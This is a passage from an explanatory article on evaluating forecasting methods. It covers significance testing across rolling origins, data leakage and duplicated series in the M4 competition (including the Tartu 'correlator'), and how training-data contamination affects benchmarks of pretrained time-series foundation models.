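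The usual remedy is a rolling origin. The forecaster makes a set of forecasts, moves the origin forward, adds the new observations to the history and forecasts again, so each series provides many test periods. Doing this for M4's leading entries takes a lot of computing. Going by the running times in SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020), refitting at twelve origins on the organisers' hardware would take about ten weeks for Smyl's method and more than a year for FFORMA.

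### Testing one series at many origins

With a rolling origin, an analyst can also test whether a method's lead on a single series could be chance. The standard choice is the Diebold–Mariano test. Let $d_t$ be the difference between two methods' errors (or squared errors) for the forecast made at origin $t$. The test divides the average difference over $n$ origins by its standard error:

$$\text{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac1n\left(\gamma_0+2\sum_{i=1}^{h-1}\gamma_i\right)}}$$

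Here $h$ is the number of periods ahead, $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\gamma_i$ is the covariance between differences $i$ periods apart. The covariances are necessary because forecasts overlap. If a forecaster predicts sales twelve months ahead in both January and February, the two forecasts share eleven months, and a shock in June affects both errors. Sixty such monthly forecasts span only five separate years. The test also assumes that the average difference and its variability stay the same throughout the test period. The test is of little use for a yearly series in the original competition, which provides just six errors, all from forecasts made at the same date.

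Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, applied the test to M4 data using the free forecasting application of the same name, which compares every model with a simple benchmark by default. Gogas randomly drew 60 monthly M4 series with 150 to 500 observations and had to drop one. For each of the others, the application tuned ten models on the first 80% of the data, chose one by its accuracy within that period, and tested it on the rest, typically about five years. The benchmark was usually the Naive forecast, and the comparison used squared errors. The table gives percentages of the 59 series.

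| | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen model beat the benchmark | 69 | 69 | 61 | 36 |
| Chosen model was significantly better | 44 | 47 | 39 | 8 |
| Chosen model was significantly worse | 5 | 7 | 8 | 17 |
| Best of the ten in the test period beat the benchmark | 78 | 83 | 85 | 68 |

For forecasts one month ahead, the chosen model beat the benchmark in 69% of the series, but its lead was statistically significant in only 44%. In the other 25% where it led, the lead could have been due to chance. If no model had any real advantage, about 2.5% of series would still show a significant win, so 44% is strong evidence that models can beat the benchmark at this horizon. For forecasts twelve months ahead, significant losses were twice as common as significant wins.

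The bottom row shows the effect of choosing a model after seeing the outcomes. For forecasts twelve months ahead, the best of the ten models in hindsight beat the benchmark in 68% of series, while the model chosen beforehand beat it in only 36%.

With 59 series, the 69% has a margin of error of about twelve points either way. The percentages also depend on how the analyst sets up the problem. When Gogas trained the models to predict the change in a series instead of its level, the share of series with a lead in one-month-ahead forecasts rose from 69% to 86%, and the share with a significant lead rose from 44% to 51%.

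Gogas also simulated series for which the truth is known. Each covered 300 months, with the last 60 as the test period. In some, the target was a random walk, which no model can forecast better than Naive. In others, one predictor explained 5% (a weak signal) or 30% (a strong signal) of the monthly changes. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a model was judged to have beaten the benchmark under each of three rules.

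| Rule | Random walk | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten models in the test period has a lower error | 32 | 49 | 87 |
| Model chosen in advance has a lower error | 21–25 | 41 | 81 |
| Model chosen in advance is significantly better | 0–1 | 5 | 36 |

Without a test, a model often seems better than the benchmark when it can't be. The test removes almost all of these false claims, but also most of the true ones, including more than half of those with a strong signal. A non-significant lead on one series is therefore unproven, but may still be real. The simulation also exposed a bug in another of the application's significance tests, which had been declaring successes in 22% to 32% of the random-walk data sets, so a reported p-value can also be wrong because of a software error.

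In Gogas's study of US unemployment, boosted trees forecast the rate twelve months ahead with a typical error 19% lower than Naive's between 2010 and 2025. But the errors in that period mostly reflect a single event, the jump in unemployment from 4.4% to 14.8% in April 2020. A test that accounts for the search over ten models gave a p-value of 0.12, and the application had chosen a different model on earlier data.

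### What an average leaves out

A gap that is stable across origins can still reverse for particular kinds of forecast. *ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2025) compared 24 methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series from four competitions and broke down the sMAPE scores by condition. NHITS, a global neural network, had the lowest average sMAPE. The Theta method and an automatically selected exponential smoothing model were the two most accurate for the first period ahead, while NHITS was the most accurate for the last. Another neural network, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, ranked second on monthly data but near the bottom of a shortlist of ten on quarterly data.

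Cerqueira and colleagues also calculated each method's average error on the 10% of series where it did worst. NHITS was again best. LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, came second, although it ranked low on the ordinary average. The exponential smoothing procedure, which was second on the ordinary average, did poorly on this measure.

Their finding about hard series is less secure. In 2025 they defined a series as hard if the seasonal variant of Naive had an error in the top 10%, and simple exponential smoothing had the lowest average error on these series. *Forecasting with Deep Learning* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2024) used the top 5%, and NHITS came first. The two studies also differed in their horizons, their frequencies and how they tuned the network, so any of these differences could explain the change. A forecaster can't act on either result directly because, unlike the horizon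 and the frequency, which series will prove hard isn't known until the outcomes arrive.

The 2024 study also found that NHITS beat Theta on only about half of 99,140 series, despite its lower average error, so its wins must have been larger on average than its losses. The lower average matters to a company with thousands of products, but someone who forecasts a single series has little reason to expect NHITS to do better.

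### Other collections of series

About 95% of the series in *ModelRadar* come from M4, so its overall ranking is little evidence of how well M4's results transfer to other data. *A Strong Baseline for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2020) tested its method on more than M4. M4's best weekly methods were quite different from its overall winners. Godahewa and her colleagues suspect this is because a year has about 52.18 weeks, a long and uneven cycle that many methods handle badly, so they combined four methods suited to such data. Since M4 has only 359 weekly series, they built five more weekly collections from data recorded at shorter intervals. The combination was significantly better than the benchmarks overall, and consistent results across six collections are better evidence than a small lead in one.

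A modest change in the data can also change the size of a gap. Castle and colleagues varied the average growth rate in their simulated yearly series and compared Theta with Cardt, the version of Card that includes THIMA.log. Cardt's sMAPE was lower than Theta's at every growth rate, by 0.6 points at 1% a year, 2.7 points at 3% and 7.7 points at 5%. A company whose sales barely grow would therefore gain little from switching from Theta to Cardt.

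### When a difference matters in practice

With enough series, a significance test can detect differences that no user would notice. In the rerun of M4's benchmarks, the Theta method's monthly sMAPE rose by 0.010 points, with a standard error of 0.004. This increase is statistically significant if the series are independent, but it is less than a thousandth of the method's score.

One way to handle small gaps is to set a minimum difference. In Gogas's application, a model counts as useful only if its lead is significant and its error is at least 10% lower than the benchmark's. In *ModelRadar*, two methods count as equivalent on a series if their sMAPE scores differ by less than 10%. By this standard, NHITS and the classical methods, especially exponential smoothing, were equivalent on a substantial share of the series.

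Smyl's average sMAPE was 3% lower than the runner-up's and 9.4% lower than Comb's. For a shop that sells about 100 bicycles a month, Smyl's average monthly error would be about a third of a bicycle smaller than the runner-up's. Both leads are below 10%, but that threshold is only a convention. A 3% improvement might save a retailer with millions of products a lot of money, if more accurate forecasts reduced its costs.

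Hewamalage and colleagues point out that small gains in accuracy need not bring significant business value. They cite a study of the M5 sales data in which simple methods sometimes led to better inventory decisions than sophisticated machine learning ones. A business choosing between two methods should therefore run both sets of forecasts through its own ordering rules and compare the cost of unsold stock and missed sales.

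### How to read a reported gap

1. Check that both methods forecast the same withheld values, and that the scores use the same formulas and the same weights for each frequency. Check too that neither method could have learned from those values beforehand.
2. Convert the gap into points of sMAPE and into a percentage of the better-known method's error. If rerunning a benchmark with other software moves its score by as much, don't attribute the gap to the method.
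3. Look for the standard error of the paired differences. If there is none and the forecasts are public, calculate it.
4. Repeat the calculation with an average correlation of 0.001 between series, or group the series by end date. Treat a gap that disappears as unproven.
5. Find out whether the test used ranks or average errors, how many methods the researchers tried, and whether they chose the winner before or after seeing the outcomes.
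6. Look for results from several origins. If there is only one, the gap describes one period.
7. Find the scores for the frequency and horizon that you need, and check how many series they include.
8. Decide what improvement would justify the cost of switching, preferably before looking at the results.

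## Leaked information and the reuse of M4 after 2018

M4's organisers kept the continuations of the 100,000 series secret, but because the series end at different times, some histories showed what came next in others. Suppose one daily series is a share price up to 30 April, and another is the value up to 30 September of a fund that holds mostly that share. The fund's values for early May show how the share price moved after 30 April. An entrant could use this without knowing any dates or names, by noticing that the last weeks of the share price have the same shape as a stretch in the middle of the fund's history.

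### The correlator

A class of 24 students and an instructor at the University of Tartu in Estonia built a method on this idea for M4's daily series. Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues (2020), in *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition*, call it the correlator. It works as follows:

1. Take the last 14 values of the series to be forecast.
2. Calculate their correlation with every run of 14 consecutive values in all 4,227 daily series, provided that at least 14 more values follow the run.
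3. Choose the run with the highest correlation, and give up if that correlation is below 0.9999.
4. Rescale the 14 values that follow the run and use them as the forecast.
5. If the forecast varies more than 2.5 times as much as the last 14 values did, try the next best run.

The rescaling gives the matched run the same mean and spread as the end of the series. If $\bar a$ and $s_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of the last 14 values, and $\bar b$ and $s_b$ those of the matched run, a later value $b$ becomes the forecast

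$$\hat y=\bar a+\frac{s_a}{s_b}\,(b-\bar b)$$

With three values instead of 14, suppose the share price ends with 50, 52 and 51, and the fund contains the run 100, 104, 102, followed by 108 and 110. The correlation is 1 and the fund varies twice as much, so the forecasts are 51 + 6/2 = 54 and 51 + 8/2 = 55.

When the correlator found no match, the team used the median of five ordinary forecasts, including Naive, exponential smoothing and two ARIMA models. This median alone had an OWA of 0.995 on the daily series, hardly better than Naive. Adding the correlator lowered the OWA to 0.903, so the correlator supplied about 95% of the improvement over Naive. It made forecasts for only 518 series, but its errors on those were about 91% smaller than Naive's (an OWA of 0.092).

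The forecasts the team submitted scored 0.930 because the program had two bugs. One switched the correlator off for the second half of the daily series, and the other made step 5 compare the forecast with the wrong values. Ingel and colleagues later found that a threshold of 0.999 would have given 0.863, but they learned this only from the published outcomes.

Daily series are 4% of M4, so even the corrected correlator would have lowered an entrant's overall OWA by less than 0.004. That is small compared with Smyl's winning margin of 0.017, but close to the 0.005 that separated second place from fifth.

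### Future data and faulty data

The team could not tell during the competition whether a match came from an earlier or a later period. After the organisers released the starting dates, Ingel and colleagues found that the correlator had used data from the future in 26% of cases. Restricting it to past data raised the OWA only from 0.903 to 0.917, so most of its success must have had another cause.

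They think the cause is faulty data. A share price may happen to repeat an old pattern for two weeks, but there is no reason for it to keep repeating it almost exactly for the next two. To investigate, they slid whole series along each other and looked for a correlation of at least 0.995 over the entire overlap. After they discarded false matches caused by a single big jump, 1,004 series remained, almost a quarter of the daily data. The table shows how accurately the matches would have forecast these series.

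| Type of match | Series | OWA of forecasts from the match |
|---|---|---|
| The end of a series repeats its own beginning | 12 | 0.482 |
| The end of each series matches the beginning of the other | 202 | 0.030 |
| Two series match on the same dates | 23 | 0.202 |
| Two series match on different dates | 767 | 0.166 |

Some of these overlaps are thousands of days long. One series can be cut into three long pieces and rearranged to give almost exactly another series. Two others supposedly start on the same day but are nearly identical only after one is shifted. Ingel and colleagues suspect that the data contain duplicated stretches, pieces in the wrong order and incorrect starting dates, probably inherited from the databases that M4 drew on.

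If some starting dates are wrong, however, the 26% is uncertain too. Two series that cover the same period would appear to cover different periods, and the correlator's use of future data would look like use of past data. The division between the two causes is therefore only approximate. In either case, the correlator would be of little use to a company, which has neither future data nor a database with many accidental copies.

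Ingel and colleagues recommend that future competitions publish the dates, so that entrants can avoid using later data. The organisers withheld the dates because publishing them would make it easier to look up what happened next. Publishing them would also leave the duplicates in place. Organisers can now look for duplicates with software for the statistical language R, which compares the end of every series with all the others and lists the matches. It reports whether each match is exact or differs by a constant, and whether enough values follow it to help with a forecast.

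### Whether leakage explains the success of global methods

A global method learns from all the series at once, so it could pick up such patterns without its designer knowing. For example, Smyl's network might learn that a certain kind of boom ends in a slump, because many of the series contain the same recession. It could then forecast a slump for series that end just before that recession.

M4's results suggest that near-copies helped the winners little. The daily series contain the most matches, yet Smyl's entry and FFORMA both did worse than Naive2 on them. The correlator found a match for only 0.8% of yearly series, 1.9% of quarterly and 2.8% of monthly ones, and these groups decided the competition. FFORMA could also make little use of near-copies, because nearly all the methods it combines are local. But the correlator detects only almost perfect matches, so these figures do not rule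 out weaker leakage through shared recessions.

Castle and colleagues had the same concern about methods that use the whole database, and tested Smyl's published program on data where leakage is impossible. They used 10,000 yearly series from their simulation of M4, in which each series has its own shocks, so one series contains no information about another's future. Every method forecast six years ahead from 28 years of history. Castle and colleagues developed two of the methods, Cardt and THIMA.log, after the competition.

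| Method | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Smyl's method, trained on all series together | 13.06 | 3.00 |
| Cardt | 13.92 | 3.24 |
| THIMA.log | 14.43 | 3.41 |
| Theta | 16.07 | 3.86 |
| Naive | 17.79 | 4.46 |
| Smyl's method, trained on each series separately | 17.80 | 4.29 |

Smyl's method kept its lead, finishing 0.86 points ahead of Cardt. Because these series are independent, the simple standard error applies, and for a typical spread of paired differences it would be less than a tenth of that gap. The lead depends on the measure, however, since the two methods tied at 13.9% on MAPE.

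When Castle and colleagues trained the method on one series at a time, its sMAPE rose to that of Naive. Its one-year-ahead forecasts were clearly worse, with a MASE of 2.25 against 1.63 for Naive. Twenty-eight observations are far too few to train a neural network, so the method's accuracy came from what it had learned across series.

A global method can therefore win without leakage, but the test does not measure how much leakage helped in M4. The simulation also suits a global method unusually well, because all 10,000 series follow the same equations and anything the network learns from one applies to the rest. M4, by contrast, mixes bicycle sales with birth rates. This difference may be the only reason Smyl's advantage over Cardt was larger in the simulation (6% on sMAPE) than in M4 (3% on OWA).

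### Testing on values that everyone knows

Since the organisers released the withheld values in July 2018, researchers have been able to tune their methods to M4's outcomes, as they could with M3's. Even an honest researcher can gain an advantage this way. Suppose a group tries 20 equally good versions of a network, and their OWAs on M4 differ by chance with a standard deviation of 0.005. The best of the 20 will on average score 0.009 better than a typical version, which is more than half of Smyl's winning margin. If the group publishes only that version, readers see an improvement that would probably disappear on new data. The same happens across a field if many groups test ideas on M4 and only the successful ones publish.

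Researchers can avoid this leak by holding out the last values of the histories, as the original entrants had to, making every choice about their method on those values, and using the official outcomes only once. Readers cannot confirm that researchers did this, whereas the 2018 deadline ensured that entrants made their choices before the outcomes were available.

Researchers can also choose which collections of series to report. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Roque and colleagues in which 46% of the models compared could each be made to look like the best by choosing just four test sets. Neural networks gained more from such a choice than classical methods did.

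In 2019, Boris Oreshkin and colleagues introduced N-BEATS, a pure neural network that made the first well-known improvement on Smyl's score. They reported an OWA of 0.795, about 3% better than Smyl's 0.821. This showed that a neural network can do well on M4 without a statistical component. The outcomes were already public, however, so this was not a competition result.

Readers comparing later scores should first check how each paper reports the original entries. If it lists Smyl's entry at 0.821 and Naive2 with an sMAPE of 13.564 and a MASE of 1.912, it probably uses the official data and calculation. If it lists Smyl's entry at 0.833, it probably averages the OWAs of the six frequencies. In that case, a new method that scores 0.825 in the same paper has beaten Smyl's entry, although its score looks worse than the official 0.821.

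### M4 in pretrained models and current benchmarks

Since about 2023, much forecasting research has turned to pretrained models, also called time series foundation models. A developer trains one large network on a huge collection of series, and users apply it to their own data without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. Well-known families include Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai.

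M4 is a doubtful choice for zero-shot tests, which make sense only if the model has not seen the test data. Ansari and colleagues, who introduced Chronos in 2024, trained it on M4's monthly, weekly, daily and hourly series and kept the yearly and quarterly ones for testing. The published training collections of TimesFM and Moirai also include M4. Training on the histories alone gives a model no more information than Smyl's network had in 2018, so it is fair in the M4 competition, but the resulting forecasts are not zero-shot. Training on the withheld values would invalidate the test.

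The problem extends well beyond M4. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 pretrained models and found 401 data sets, 94% of which had been used to train at least one of the models. The same data often circulate under several names or at different scales. For example, one electricity data set in the Monash archive is part of another data set, with the values divided by 1,000.

*TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 137 data sets with the training sources that developers had documented. It found 12 of them in the training data for TimesFM 2.0, 19 in the data for Chronos and 132 in the data for the first Moirai. Moirai's count is high partly because many of the 137 data sets came from a collection intended for pretraining.

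Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-Eval*, introduced a now widely used benchmark for such models. Its test data include M4, and it comes with a training collection that does not overlap with the tests. The paper warns that TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai had all been trained on some of the test data. *TS-Arena* (2025) notes that GIFT-Eval flags possible leakage, but argues that flagging does not make the comparison fair, because nobody knows how much any leakage improved the flagged score.

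GIFT-Eval weights the M4 series differently from the competition. The published counts imply that M4 supplies 99,974 of GIFT-Eval's 144,246 series, or 69%. But GIFT-Eval averages over 97 combinations of data set, frequency and horizon, and only six of them come from M4. The 359 weekly series together count as much as the 48,000 monthly ones. The counts also imply that GIFT-Eval labels all of M4 as economics and finance, including the demographic series.

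The measures have changed too. GIFT-Eval (Aksu and colleagues, 2024) uses MAPE for point forecasts, even though MAPE is biased toward low forecasts, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for whole distributions. CRPS is approximately the average pinball loss over a range of percentiles, such as the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th. Both measures are divided by the seasonal Naive method's score. The next table gives the resulting CRPS for several methods on M4, where lower is better.

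| Method | All six frequencies | Yearly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.729 | 0.848 | 0.853 |
| Moirai, large | 0.736 | 0.775 | 0.788 |
| Chronos, base | 0.768 | 0.978 | 0.840 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.825 | 0.942 | 0.823 |
| Automatic Theta | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.797 |

Chronos did worse than ARIMA on yearly and quarterly series, which its developers had kept out of its training, so its better overall score must come from the four frequencies it had trained on. Leakage may explain this pattern, but pretrained models may also have less of an advantage on short series with few observations per year. TimesFM also trained on M4 and still did worse than Theta on yearly and quarterly series.

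Moirai provides better evidence. Aksu and colleagues retrained it on their separate collection, and the scores in their main tables match those of the retrained version. The large model therefore had the best average rank on M4 without having been trained on it. But the medium-sized model, trained in the same way, had a CRPS of 1.04, which is worse than the score from repeating last year's values.

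Several of the 2026 studies described earlier still use M4, some of them with OWA. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) combines it with the first and third M competitions and a set of tourism series, and weights the results by the number of series, so M4 supplies well over 90% of the score. It reports MASE and a scaled CRPS, but not sMAPE, on both this collection and GIFT-Eval. The model learns only from simulated series, so it has not seen M4 during training, although its designers could still have been influenced by what worked on M4 before.

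### How much contamination changes a score

No study has directly measured how much a pretrained model gains from having M4 in its training data. Estimates for other datasets range from no reduction in error to a reduction of about half.

Aksu and colleagues compared the retrained Moirai with the original, which had trained on some of the test data. On medium-horizon forecasts of Seattle traffic recorded every five minutes, the original large model had a CRPS of 0.31 and the retrained one 0.65. Both scored 0.30 on restaurant visits, and the retrained model was slightly better on one set of daily traffic data. The two training collections differ in many other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole Seattle gap.

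Related series can leak information even if the test series itself is absent, as in M4. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz, who forecast metro use in Madrid with a model trained on bus, road and train traffic. When the training data extended into the test period, the error was 43% lower. Meyer and colleagues then tested a harder case by training two small networks on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and using them to forecast a different index, the S&P 500, in 2020. One network's training data covered the seven indices only up to December 2019, while the other's also included the crash of early 2020.

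Until the start of May, the second network had an average error of about 190 points, compared with 217 for the first, and was better in eight of ten runs. After that, the two networks were equally accurate. So even seven leaking series among 484 reduced the error by 12% during the crash. The second network also had an extra year of data, but if that had helped in general, the advantage should have lasted beyond the start of May.

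Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) made the most careful measurement so far in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, and found little effect. They used daily rainfall from American weather stations. The training files of Chronos contain data from some of these stations but not from their neighbours, so they could compare 299 stretches of data that were in the files with 300 that were not, all from the same years. They measured cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the values that occurred.

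Chronos did slightly worse on rainfall from stations in its training data than on rainfall from other stations. The stations it had trained on were harder to forecast in general. Five models from other families also did worse on them, and the published training data for those models do not include these stations. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimate that having seen the data improved Chronos's score by at most 5% to 6%. Their study could reliably detect only an effect of 11.5% or more, so a small benefit remains possible.

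They also added copies of series to the training data to find out when a model begins to memorise. A small Chronos model needed to see an exact copy about 20 times and a large one eight to ten times, while in normal training a model sees each day of rainfall only about once. TimesFM also responded to near-copies, after about 40 exposures. This could matter for M4, where a quarter of the daily series closely match another series or another part of themselves, so a model sees some movements several times in a single pass through the data.

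The rainfall study would have missed any effect if it had relied on MASE. About 73% of the days were dry, so the models' median forecast was zero on most days. As a result, models of very different sizes had exactly the same MASE on at least 97% of the stretches. M4 contains no zeros, so it does not have this problem.

When a developer has not published a model's training data, Li and colleagues check whether the model was trained on a particular data set by briefly training it on that data set. If its error falls quickly while its weights hardly change, they take this as a sign that it had already been trained on the data. Easy data produce the same pattern, so they compare the model with others that were not trained on the data set. Yang and colleagues tried one part of this method, the change in the weights. It detected the copies they had planted but failed to identify the rainfall data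 that Chronos had been trained on.

A simpler solution is to test models on data that did not exist when they were trained. Meyer and colleagues propose letting developers train on anything but requiring every test value to be later than the last training value of any model in the comparison. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) introduces a benchmark with dated tasks that its developers can keep refreshing for this purpose. Under this rule, M4 cannot be used to compare current pretrained models, because its series were all complete by the end of 2017. Researchers can still use it to test local methods, which learn nothing from other series, as long as they do not tune those methods to the published outcomes.

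New data make comparisons between models fair, but you can't tell from a model's scores on old and new data how much it gained from leakage. In the rainfall study, data recorded after Chronos was released were easier to forecast, by about twice the difference between the two groups of stations, so comparing old and new scores would mostly have measured a change in the weather.

*TS-Arena* goes further and has modellers register their forecasts before the outcomes exist. Makridakis's main objection to live forecasting in M4 was the time it would take entrants. That objection is much weaker now that a pretrained model can produce new forecasts automatically.
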